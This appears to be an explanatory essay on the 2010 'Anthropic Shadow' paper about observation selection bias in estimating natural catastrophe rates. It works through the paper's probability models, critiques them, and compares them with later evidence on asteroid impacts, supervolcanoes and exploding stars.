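# The 2010 "Anthropic Shadow" paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom: its argument and its model

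## Observation selection before the paper, 2002 to 2009

In *Anthropic Shadow*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that Earth's geological record makes some natural catastrophes look rarer than they are, because the worst of them would have left nobody to find the traces. They called this gap in the record the anthropic shadow. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly by counting past events, so a bias in the count also biases the estimate. Ćirković was an astronomer in Belgrade, and Sandberg and Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

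Geologists have found no sign that an asteroid 100 kilometres across, far larger than the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, hit Earth in the last million years. Ćirković and colleagues pointed out that geologists could never find such a sign, because the impact would have left no humans to look for it. This raises the question of whether a quiet geological past shows that Earth is safe. The 2010 paper based its answer on about eight years of earlier work, most of it by the same people, and some of the problems that answer later faced were already visible in that work.

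### The net and the observer

Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) takes an opening example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. If you catch a hundred fish in a pond and all of them are longer than six inches, that is evidence that the pond holds no small fish only if your net could have caught them. A bias that comes from how you collect your data is called a selection effect.

Bayes's rule shows what goes wrong. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence:

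P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in equals its prior probability, P(H), times the likelihood, P(E | H), which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. When you compare two hypotheses, the last term cancels, and the rule becomes a rule about odds:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

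Let H₁ be "every fish in the pond is longer than six inches" and H₂ be "half of them are shorter". If the net takes fish at random, a catch of a hundred long fish has likelihood 1 under H₁ and (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, under H₂, so it is nearly conclusive evidence for H₁. If the net can only hold long fish, and the pond has enough of them to fill it under either hypothesis, the likelihood is 1 under both. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the catch does not change the odds.

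An observation selection effect arises when only some outcomes leave anyone in a position to observe them. Bostrom distinguishes this from a similar case in a story he quotes from Francis Bacon. A man in a temple is looking at a picture of people who made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and he asks where he can see those who made their vows and drowned. Bostrom considers this an ordinary selection effect, since someone on shore could have noticed that sailors were missing. If a planet were sterilized, no one there would be left to notice.

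Bostrom's own example is the evolution of intelligent life. That it happened on Earth doesn't show that it is likely on similar planets, because every observer comes from a planet where it happened, however rare such planets are. Bostrom imagines polling all the intelligent species in the cosmos by telepathy. Each would report that intelligent life evolved on its planet, whether this is easy or hard, so the replies wouldn't help decide between the two hypotheses. This holds only if both hypotheses make it likely that intelligent life arises somewhere. If one of them makes it so improbable that the whole cosmos would most likely have none, our existence counts against that hypothesis.

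Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White reject even the first step of this argument. They hold that the fact to explain is why life arose on this planet in particular, which is more likely if life arises easily. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong way to understand the problem. When the question is whether life survived rather than whether it evolved, the same disagreement determines whether Earth's survival is evidence that Earth was safe.

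### Reasoning as a random observer

Bostrom needed a positive rule as well as a warning, because without one astronomers could not test their theories by observation. They measure the temperature of the microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, at about 2.7 kelvin. But in a big enough universe, some deluded observer will get any given reading. If the evidence is only that somebody measured 2.7 kelvin, a theory that puts the true value at 3.1 explains it just as well.

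Bostrom fixes this with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist in your reference class. If the 3.1 theory were true, almost nobody would measure 2.7, so our measuring it is strong evidence against the theory. In a simpler example, a dungeon holds a hundred prisoners, each alone in a cell. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that their cell is blue.

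The rule gets harder to apply when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true. In another of Bostrom's thought experiments, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, with a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You wake in one of the rooms, in the dark, knowing all this. Under SSA alone, you start with a probability of 1/2 for tails. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black. The probability of seeing a black beard is 1 if the coin landed tails and 1/2 if it landed heads, so your confidence in tails should rise to 2/3.

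If the machine makes a rock instead of the white-bearded man, you could not have found yourself being the rock, so your black beard is no longer informative and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Your beliefs should therefore depend on who or what belongs in the reference class, the set of observers from which you reason as if you had been drawn. Rocks are excluded, but it is less clear whether chimpanzees and Neanderthals are, and Bostrom never fixes a single boundary.

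A second principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), would change the starting probabilities. It treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the dark room, heads would then begin at 2/3, because it produces twice as many people, and the black beard would bring it back to 1/2. Bostrom rejects SIA, chiefly because of what it implies about physics. Suppose that two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Someone who accepts SIA would conclude that the theory with more observers is about a trillion times likelier, and that physicists need not run an experiment to decide between them. If the choice is between a finite and an infinite universe, SIA makes the infinite one certain. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, also found no compelling reason to accept SIA, so both he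 and Bostrom had argued against it before the 2010 paper.

Suppose a universe has a thousand planets like Earth, and observers appear only on those that survive a long period of possible catastrophes. If the danger is small, 900 planets survive; if it is great, ten do. Under SSA, with a reference class of all the observers who exist, every observer is on a surviving planet in either case, so nobody learns anything about the danger from having survived. Under SIA, the odds of the small danger over the great one rise by a factor of ninety, assuming equal populations. If the universe has only one such planet, Bostrom's condition fails. A great danger would probably have left no observers at all, so on his own account survival does count as evidence of safety. What we may infer about the rate of asteroid strikes therefore depends on the size of the universe, though the two seem unrelated.

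By the end of the book, Bostrom has refined SSA to cover "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's experience, and has accepted that reasonable people may choose somewhat different reference classes. He therefore considers an argument from observation selection scientifically solid to the extent that it works under any reference class a reasonable person could choose. The argument about the microwave background passes this test easily. The doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in the sequence of humans that extinction will probably come soon, does badly because it requires our reference class to include people of the far future, whose minds may be very different from ours. The point about intelligent life on Earth, the closest the book comes to an argument about past catastrophes, does fairly well, provided that there are enough Earth-like planets.

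### A bound from Earth's late formation

The first attempt to derive a number from these ideas concerned fears that a new collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy Earth. Some people thought it might create a black hole or a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself), or trigger vacuum decay, in which space itself falls into a lower energy state. The standard reassurance, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees had offered in 1983, was that cosmic rays have long produced more violent collisions without harm.

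Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, replied that survival alone proves little, because observers will always find that their own planet has lasted until now. They wrote that our survival is consistent with vacuum decay sterilizing a typical region every 10,000 years, since Earth might just have been extremely lucky. This argument depends on Bostrom's condition. At such a rate, the chance of lasting 4 billion years is e^(−400,000), so only an unimaginably vast universe would contain any survivors.

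They then looked for evidence that the bias does not affect. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate of one per τ years, a planet survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). The simplest check is to look at objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years. If one had, astronomers could still detect its mass by its pull on the orbits of the other planets. Planets around other stars, and stars more than 10 billion years old, provide similar evidence.

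That check doesn't work for vacuum decay, which nobody could see coming because it would spread at the speed of light. For this case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because observers on later planets would be less likely to evolve before a catastrophe destroyed their region. Charles Lineweaver and colleagues had estimated in 2004 how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied that distribution by e^(−t/τ), with t now the formation time, and rescaled it to get the distribution that observers should expect to see. With τ at 1 billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang gets about sixty times the weight of one that formed at 9.1 billion.

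The calculation does not depend on how long observers usually take to evolve after their planet forms, which is unknown. The chance of surviving until the planet forms and then until observers evolve is a product of two factors. The second is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels, assuming that the time observers need does not depend on when their planet formed.

Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only about one observer in twenty would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth or later. This rules out a shorter τ at 95% confidence. The limit is 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The calculation treats Earth as a random draw from the planets that have observers, which amounts to using SSA without naming it.

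The result seems fairly robust on its own terms. Tegmark and Bostrom expected errors of 10 or 20% from their assumptions about planet formation and the steadiness of the catastrophe rate, and allowed that a fuller calculation might shift the bound by a factor of order one. They also used the bound to limit the risk from colliders. The Brookhaven safety report had estimated that natural triggers were at least a thousand times as frequent as the collider's own. Combined with the bound, this puts the annual risk from accelerators below one in 10¹².

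Ćirković and colleagues later praised this as a way to avoid the selection effect. But the bound covers only catastrophes that permanently sterilize a planet. It excludes a supervolcanic eruption that would have wiped out early humans but spared bacteria, and any catastrophe that people might bring on themselves.

### The Goldilocks problem

The next step concerned disasters of that middling kind, although its author was addressing a different dispute, over the "rare Earth" hypothesis. Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee set out this hypothesis in 2000. It holds that complex life is very uncommon in the galaxy. One argument for it is that Earth had few enough mass extinctions to let life continue, but enough to clear the way for new kinds of animals. According to this argument, most planets would have too many or too few, so most will have no intelligent life.

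Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, disputed this argument. He granted that the balance looks delicate. The object that struck at the end of the Cretaceous, about 65 million years ago, was between 10 and 20 kilometres across, and a much smaller or much larger one would have meant no humans today. But it does not follow that no other intelligent species would have arisen by now. More important for later work, he argued that we cannot use the record to judge what is normal, because we could only have found a past that led to us.

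To show this, Ćirković built a single-event model in which a catastrophe happens with probability P and humans survive it with probability Q. He divided P by the probability that the catastrophe happened given that we exist, and called the result the overconfidence parameter, η. With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, η is 5.5. The 2010 paper uses the same model and numbers, and credits the earlier work in a footnote.

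In 2007 Ćirković's conclusion was mostly agnostic. If our record is so heavily filtered, nobody can use it to show that Earth's history was special, and searching for life elsewhere is still worthwhile. He pointed to the star Tau Ceti, which is about twice as old as the Sun and may have ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it. Evidence from such places, whose history did not affect whether we exist, could show what an ordinary planet endures.

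Yet Ćirković also made the stronger claim that the bias has a direction, and that we tend to underestimate the true risk. One of his footnotes describes how the bias could run the opposite way. If evolution needs catastrophes to make room for new forms, all observers will find enough of them in their own past, even where the true rate is well below the one their record suggests. The single-event model excludes this possibility because it treats our existence as certain if no catastrophe happens.

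Bostrom and Ćirković later edited a book on global catastrophic risks, and its chapter *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008) covered the subject alongside the doomsday argument and the question of why we have seen no aliens. Although Bostrom co-wrote the 2010 paper, it makes little use of his *Anthropic Bias*, citing it only in a footnote on the general literature. Ćirković and colleagues start from Bayes's rule, with our existence as the evidence, and never mention SSA or a reference class. At one point they imagine a set of Earth-like planets facing different hazards, but they state no principle for how the inhabitants of a surviving planet should reason about having survived. In a later critique, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas wrote that the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues was hard to decipher.

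## The paper's claim and its two models, 2010

"Anthropic Shadow" (2010) argues that histories that leave observers contain fewer deadly events than histories in general. A rate estimated from the historical record will therefore be too low, on average, for any event that could have left no observers. This sampling bias does not affect harmless events such as meteor showers, which are as common in histories with observers as in those without.

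Ćirković and colleagues write in the abstract that scientists "systematically" underestimate such catastrophes, but in the introduction they write only that the bias can lead to underestimates. They also limit the claim to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that have sufficiently uncertain rates, and whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. A passing star that pulled Earth out of its orbit would be deadly, but astronomers can estimate the chance of that from the stars they see nearby, so their estimate does not depend on Earth's having survived.

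The argument involves two rates. The true rate is the objective chance of a catastrophe per period, which the paper calls "a priori" and describes as "given by Nature". The observed rate is the frequency of catastrophes in the surviving record, which the paper calls "a posteriori". In a flow chart, the authors show standard risk analysis going straight from the observed rate to a forecast, and they add a correction between the two.

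### One eruption

To show how large the bias could be, "Anthropic Shadow" reuses the single-event model from Ćirković's 2007 paper, in which P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that humans survive it. The catastrophe in this example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano that erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, and the period is a million years.

There are three possible outcomes. The million years pass quietly, with probability 1 − P. Or the volcano erupts and humans survive, with probability PQ. Or it erupts and kills everyone, with probability P(1 − Q), and nobody is left to ask about it. Given that we exist, only the two outcomes with survivors remain, and Bayes's rule gives the eruption's share of them:

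P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The paper's example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 would have an eruption, and the inhabitants would survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past. So an eruption with a 50% chance of happening appears in only about 9% of the pasts that anyone can examine.

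The overconfidence parameter η divides the true chance by this smaller number:

η = P / P(catastrophe | we exist) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

For the paper's example, η is 0.5 divided by 1/11, or 5.5. The formula is easier to understand as η = P + (1 − P)/Q. If everyone always survives (Q = 1), η is 1 and there is no bias. η is also 1 if the eruption is certain (P = 1), because then every inhabited planet has had one. For a given Q, η rises toward 1/Q as the eruption gets rarer.

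| True chance P | Chance of survival Q | Chance it happened, given that we exist | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 50.5 |

Ćirković and colleagues remark that the bias is strongest for low-probability events. This is true of the ratio, which η measures, but the absolute gap is small for such events. The probability falls from 1% to 0.1% in the second row, compared with a fall from 50% to 9% in the first.

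As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. At Q = 0 the chance that the catastrophe is in our past is zero, whatever the value of P. The formula therefore shows that people on a surviving planet would find the same clean record whether P is 0.001 or 0.999. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that for events certain to extinguish humanity "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". But out of a thousand planets, 999 would still have people on them if P is 0.001, and only one would if P is 0.999. The paper does not discuss whether that difference is itself evidence.

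### What the 5.5 compares

The calculation takes P, the eruption's real probability, as known to be 0.5. Someone who knows this, and knows that humans survived, should give a probability of 1/11 to an eruption having happened. The paper explains this result by saying that the real probability is "5.5 times our initial estimate", but the 1/11 is not an estimate of P.

Suppose that the people on the 550 inhabited planets estimate the chance of an eruption by counting eruptions in their one period. On 500 planets they find none and put the chance at 0. On the other 50 they find one and put the chance at 1, which is twice the true figure. The average of all their estimates is 1/11, although nobody arrives at that figure. So η compares the true chance with the average record among survivors, across many worlds that share the same P.

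With a longer record, a typical survivor does see the average. Thomas considers a long run of periods, each with the same P and Q, and shows that anyone still there at the end should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of them. (The chance of lasting a hundred such periods is 0.55¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶.) But this calculation assumes the rate, which is what a geologist is trying to infer from the record. Thomas warns that multiplying the recorded rate by 5.5 doesn't give the true one. Estimating it requires considering many possible values of P and calculating how probable the evidence would be under each, a step the single-event model doesn't include.

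The paper's vocabulary makes the mistake easy to miss. "Anthropic Shadow" defines η as the "a priori" probability divided by the "a posteriori" probability. In the derivation, the "a posteriori" probability is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a particular event happened given that we exist. Two pages later, the paper uses the same phrase for the distribution that scientists build from craters and ash layers. If the two were the same, η would be a correction factor for the scientists' estimates, but the derivation does not show that they are.

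### A series of disasters

The paper's other model allows for many possible disasters and for unknown rates, both of which a geologist would need. It divides the past into N slots. In each slot a disaster happens with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β, which corresponds to 1 − Q in the single-event model. Observers exist today only if no disaster was lethal, and they find k disasters in their record.

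The probability of both surviving and having k disasters on record is the joint likelihood. Any particular choice of k slots has a disaster in each of them, and none elsewhere, with probability αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. All k disasters must also spare the observers, which has probability (1 − β)ᵏ. There are C(N,k) ways to choose the slots, so:

P(k, survival | α, β) = C(N,k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ (1 − β)ᵏ

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom introduce this expression as holding when N and α are small, but it holds without either condition if the slots are independent and each contains at most one disaster. In their worked example, N = 4 and k = 2, so the expression becomes 6α²(1 − α)²(1 − β)². If each slot has a 50% chance of a disaster and each disaster has a 90% chance of killing everyone, the probability of surviving with two disasters on record is about 0.4%. If each disaster has only a 10% chance of killing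 everyone, the probability is about 30%.

The authors then suppose that we know nothing about α and β beforehand, and give every pair of values between 0 and 1 equal prior weight. To find the overall probability of the evidence, they integrate the joint likelihood over both. The part containing α integrates to 1/(N + 1), and the part containing β to 1/(k + 1), so the total is

P(k, survival) = 1 / ((1 + k)(1 + N))

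which is 1/15 in the worked case.

They also want the probability of surviving at all, whatever the record. They leave this as a sum over every possible k, but by the binomial theorem the sum collapses to

P(survival | α, β) = (1 − αβ)ᴺ

Each slot brings a lethal disaster with probability αβ, and observers survive only if none of the N slots brings one. With four slots and β at 0.9, the chance of survival is about 9% if α is 0.5 and about 69% if α is 0.1. Survival is certain if disasters never happen or are never lethal.

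### What the series model implies about the rate

Calculating from these formulas gives two results that the paper does not contain. The minor one is a slip in equation 9, which gives the posterior distribution of α and β. Bayes's rule divides the likelihood by the overall probability of the evidence, but the printed equation multiplies by it. In the worked case the posterior should be 90α²(1 − α)²(1 − β)², but the printed formula gives 0.4α²(1 − α)²(1 − β)², which is 225 times too small everywhere. The slip therefore does not change the most probable values of α and β or the ratio between any two points.

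The result that matters more concerns α alone. The posterior is a product of one factor that contains only α and another that contains only β. The factor for α is the one you would get from tossing a coin of unknown bias N times and counting k heads. Its mean is

(k + 1) / (N + 2)

which is Laplace's old rule for estimating a chance from a count. With two disasters in four slots the mean is 1/2, the same as the observed rate. With none in four it is 1/6. These are exactly the answers you would get if the disasters were harmless and everyone always survived to count them. So when the authors' own model estimates the true rate from the record, it makes no correction for observation selection.

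This does not depend on the uniform priors either. For any prior on α, the posterior for α is the same as it would be without selection, as long as α and β are independent in the prior.

Survival affects the estimate of β. In the worked case, the mean of β falls from 1/2 before the evidence to 1/4 after it, and the probability that disasters are lethal more than half the time falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Ćirković and colleagues write that we learn nothing about how lethal disasters are when none are on record, and that high values of β become less probable as the count rises. They thus treat having survived two disasters as some evidence that such disasters are not very deadly.

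All this has to fit with the fact that survivors' records really do run low. For fixed α and β, the average record among survivors contains

α(1 − β) / (1 − αβ)

disasters per slot. This is the single-event formula in different letters, and at α = 0.5 and β = 0.9 it is again 1/11. Over four slots, the average survivor finds about 0.36 disasters, while someone watching safely from another planet would see two on average. The same model therefore says that records understate the rate by a factor of 5.5, and that a survivor who reads the rate off the record needs no correction.

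The two statements are compatible because the first fixes the true rate and averages over the records that survivors might have, while the second fixes the record and compares the true rates that might lie behind it. In the second comparison, high rates become less probable because they leave so few survivors. Suppose that half of all planets have α at 0.5 and the other half at 0.1, with β at 0.9 and four slots as before. About 88% of the surviving planets will then have α at 0.1. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom predicted that the distributions of α and β among survivors would be "strongly biased", but didn't say in which direction. Their formula for survival implies a bias towards safe planets.

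Correcting the model's estimate would require dividing the joint likelihood by the probability of survival. This gives the conditional likelihood, the probability of this record given survival. The difference can be large. With two disasters in four slots and β known to be 0.9, the joint likelihood is highest at α = 1/2, while the conditional likelihood is highest at α = 10/11. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call for a correction in that direction, but their equation 9 uses the joint likelihood and so does not make one. The later dispute is mainly about whether survivors should take their survival for granted. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay, and Thomas both argue against correcting the estimate.

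### The severity-time diagram

Neither model accounts for when a disaster happened. A lethal disaster in the first slot has the same effect as one in the last, although Earth would have had billions of years to recover from the first. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom introduce time in a sketch that also defines the term "anthropic shadow". Its axes are time, from the formation of Earth to the present, and the severity of a catastrophe. A diagonal line, the "anthropic compatibility boundary", separates events that could have happened when they did and still left observers here today, which lie below it, from those that could not. The region above the line is the shadow.

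The line is diagonal because life can recover from a severe event given enough time. "Anthropic Shadow" illustrates this with other writers' half-joking suggestion that some dinosaurs might have become intelligent. If they had, the impact 65 million years ago would have killed every observer on Earth and probably left the planet unfit to produce new ones two million years later. Observers had still appeared by one million years ago. The impact is therefore below the line at its actual date, but would probably be above it if it had happened two million years ago. Larger events stay above the line even at much earlier dates. The paper applies its point about a 100-kilometre impactor to the past 545 million years or so, the whole period with abundant animal fossils, rather than only to the last million.

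The shadow covers only the past. A giant impact could happen next year, although nobody could discover that one happened last year. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore warn against extending a curve fitted to the smaller, visible events into the shadow, because this would make the largest events look rarer than they are. They say scientists must also correct for erosion and other ordinary losses, a separate problem that mostly removes the traces of old events, while the shadow hides severe and recent ones.

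The diagram does not follow from the equations. Connecting them would require letting Q depend on an event's severity and age, and drawing the boundary where Q reaches zero. An eruption with Q = 0.1, like the one in the paper's main example, would then fall outside the shadow, since 1 in 11 survivors find such an eruption in their past. The record must be empty inside the shadow, whereas the figure of 5.5 describes a record that is only thinner than it would be without selection. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom give no equation for the boundary and say that it need not be straight, though they see a possible illustration of it in the ages and sizes of known impact craters.

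Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that their models are simple. In the single-event model, P and Q are constants that apply to one stretch of time. In the series model, they leave open whether it makes sense to divide the past into slots. The formula also requires the slots to be independent, so it would not suit comets that arrive in showers, or an eruption that left life more vulnerable to the next one. They also assume that a nonlethal disaster has no effect on whether observers appear, although they accept that a large catastrophe can redirect evolution in ways that biologists still dispute.

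Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom propose a simulation as an obvious next step, with many worlds for each pair of α and β and N chances of disaster in each world, and they promise detailed results in a forthcoming study. Simulating survival in the series model as it stands would only reproduce (1 − αβ)ᴺ. A simulation would be more useful for the complications they list at the end of the paper, such as chances of survival that change over time, several hazards acting together, and true rates that drift. They write that accurate corrections will need more complex and realistic models, except for events with Q = 0. They offer no corrected rate of their own for impacts, eruptions or exploding stars.

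## The hazards in the paper and what later evidence says

Many natural disasters meet the three conditions that Ćirković and colleagues set: a hazard must be deadly enough, uncertain enough and known mainly from records on Earth. They listed asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts (flashes of gamma rays from the most energetic explosions known) and very strong solar flares.

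The third condition depends on the available evidence as well as on the hazard. Only survivors can count the craters on Earth, but the number of asteroids now in space does not depend on whether an earlier impact killed our ancestors. A hazard can therefore come off the list when astronomers find a better way to measure it.

This helps to explain a disagreement between two papers that Bostrom co-wrote. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that there were good direct measurements of the frequency of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, free from observer selection effects. "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) lists all three as affected by such effects. It also concedes that evidence from beyond Earth reduces the bias for some of these hazards, which partly reconciles the two papers.

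### Impacts

The paper's only plot of real data shows the size of known impact craters against their age, using the Earth Impact Database as it stood in 2010. The corner for large, recent craters is empty. The one clear outlier is Chicxulub, the 180-kilometre crater in Mexico from the impact 66 million years ago. Ćirković and colleagues thought the empty corner might be a sign of their diagonal boundary.

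To judge the plot, we need to know how many craters that corner would hold without a selection effect. In *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021) estimate the impact rate without counting craters on Earth. They simulated three copies of each of 42,721 known asteroids more than 5 kilometres across in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter. The copies differed in how their orbits drifted under the slight push an asteroid gets from radiating heat. Over a billion simulated years, 49 copies hit Earth, or about 16 per full set of asteroids. A different assumption about the drift, which better matches the number of large asteroids now near Earth, roughly doubles the rate.

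They estimate that asteroids over 5 kilometres across hit Earth 16 to 32 times per billion years, including 2 to 4 impacts by asteroids over 10 kilometres, about the size of the Chicxulub impactor. A window of 10 million years should therefore contain, on average, 0.16 to 0.32 impacts by asteroids over 5 kilometres and 0.02 to 0.04 by asteroids over 10 kilometres. If impacts arrive at random, the chance of no impact in such a window is 73 to 85% for asteroids over 5 kilometres and 96 to 98% for those over 10 kilometres. The corner would probably be empty even on a planet whose inhabitants could survive any impact, so the plot gives almost no evidence of a shadow.

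Readers of the forum LessWrong reached a similar view when discussing the paper in *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*. One replotted the database and saw only a faint sign of the effect, which rested mostly on the three biggest craters since Chicxulub. Another pointed out that a logarithmic time axis produces a downward slope even from craters scattered at random, because it gives the last million years as much room as the nine million before them. The original plot used a linear axis, so that objection doesn't apply to it, but it still relies on a small number of craters. Nesvorný and colleagues count only four known craters of about 100 kilometres or more in Earth's history.

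Surveys of near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to us, now give a better measure of the danger. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) corrects the survey counts for the objects that telescopes miss, and estimates that about 830 are more than a kilometre across. Each has roughly a one in 500 million chance of hitting Earth each year, so one hits about every 640,000 years. The same model gives about 30 impacts per billion years by objects over 5 kilometres, near the top of the range that Nesvorný and colleagues found by simulating the main belt.

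Independent estimates of how often objects over 140 metres hit Earth still differ. *NEOMOD 3* gives one impact every 20,000 years, while *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives one every 11,000. The second figure is based on only three hits among 5 million simulated objects. The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, much less than the factor of 5.5 in the 2010 paper's example.

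Ćirković and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that such surveys already mattered more than craters for estimating the hazard. They kept impacts on the list partly because a population of large, dark objects might have gone unnoticed, and crater counts were part of the debate about whether it existed. Infrared telescopes have since made this less likely, because dark asteroids absorb more sunlight and give off more heat. Comets are harder to rule out. Nesvorný and colleagues left them out of their model, though they consider the contribution from comets negligible. Astronomers know of only two near-Earth asteroids of about 10 kilometres or more, and one of 100 kilometres, the size of the impactor in the 2010 paper's illustration, would be very hard to miss.

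The Moon offers a second check, since an impact there would have left us alive to study it. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought this record unusable in practice, because nobody could precisely date a large set of lunar craters and most of the big ones came from an exceptional bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Planetary scientists have since found ways to date more craters. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, dated 111 of them by measuring how warm the surrounding ground stayed at night. A fresh crater is surrounded by many large rocks that hold their heat, and smaller impacts break these rocks up over time.

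They found that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago. A set of 38 craters on Earth shows a similar rise, which suggests that Earth has few older craters because fewer objects hit it, rather than because erosion removed them. But this comparison mainly tests for erosion, because its terrestrial craters start at 20 kilometres. An asteroid of about a kilometre can make a crater that size and would probably not have ended our lineage. The lunar record also reveals little about the largest impacts, because Earth receives about 20 for every one on the Moon. The rates above therefore imply only 0.1 to 0.2 lunar impacts by a 10-kilometre asteroid in a billion years.

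Lunar dating also supports a warning in the 2010 paper that an average rate can hide large changes over time. In *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026) examined seven large lunar craters estimated to be 760 to 820 million years old. They traced the craters to the breakup of an asteroid at least 100 kilometres across, next to a region of the main belt where Jupiter's gravity throws debris towards the inner planets. Today's rate may also be unusual. Nesvorný and colleagues suggest that there may now be two to three times as many large near-Earth asteroids as the long-term average. If so, estimates based on today's asteroids would overstate the long-term hazard.

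Astronomers can estimate the near-term risk of an asteroid impact by tracking individual asteroids, without using a long-run impact rate. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that they have identified the paths of 95% of asteroids over a kilometre across, and puts the chance of one that size hitting Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. The long-run rate alone would give about 1 in 6,400.

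### Supervolcanoes

Ćirković and colleagues called supervolcanism perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe originating on Earth. It fits their third condition better than impacts do, because geologists have to estimate how often these eruptions happen from traces such as calderas, ash layers and ice cores, while impact rates can also be estimated by surveying the sky. They took supervolcanism seriously partly because of the suggestion that volcanism triggered the end-Permian extinction 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species. They also said the Toba eruption might have cut the human population to about 1,000, and described supervolcanism as "perhaps the single almost-realized existential catastrophe".

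Toba was a single explosive eruption, while the volcanism that scientists link to the end-Permian extinction was a flood basalt, an outpouring of lava that can continue for hundreds of thousands of years. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, flood basalts occur about once every 20 to 30 million years.

The case for a near-extinction at Toba has weakened since 2010. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reviewed the evidence in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Some climate records show no severe volcanic winter in Africa at the time, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. These records could still miss a short disaster followed by a quick recovery. The genetic evidence against a near-extinction seems stronger, because most other great apes did not go through a population bottleneck around then, though eastern chimpanzees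 and Sumatran orangutans may have. By 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh judged it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, and noted that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could.

The 2010 paper's model supports the same conclusion. With P still at 0.5, suppose Q is 0.1 for a deadly Toba and 0.9 for a mild one. Given that we survived, the chance of finding the eruption in our past is 9% if Toba was deadly and 47% if it was mild. If we count survival as part of the evidence, the probabilities are 5% and 45%. Finding Toba on record therefore favours the mild version by a factor of about five if we take survival as given, or nine if we count it as evidence.

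Estimates of how often supereruptions happen have risen, as Ćirković and colleagues would have expected. For eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of one every 17,000. If the newer figure is right, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen in 200,000 years. If each eruption were likely to kill everyone, surviving that many would take extraordinary luck, and survivors should expect to find few of them on record.

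ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a range from one eruption as large as Toba every 60,000 years to one every 6 million. Volcanoes easily meet the paper's condition of uncertainty, but this hundredfold range is too wide for anyone to detect a bias of the size in the paper's example from the record alone.

### Exploding stars

A supernova or gamma-ray burst close enough to Earth could strip away much of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Traces of past explosions in ice cores and other deposits are fragmentary, so astronomers mostly estimate the rate by counting explosions in galaxies like the Milky Way. This gives a rate per galaxy, from which they work out how many would happen near enough to the Sun to do harm. An explosion in a distant galaxy could not have stopped us from existing, so our survival does not bias the count. Every gamma-ray burst astronomers had detected by 2010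 came from outside our galaxy.

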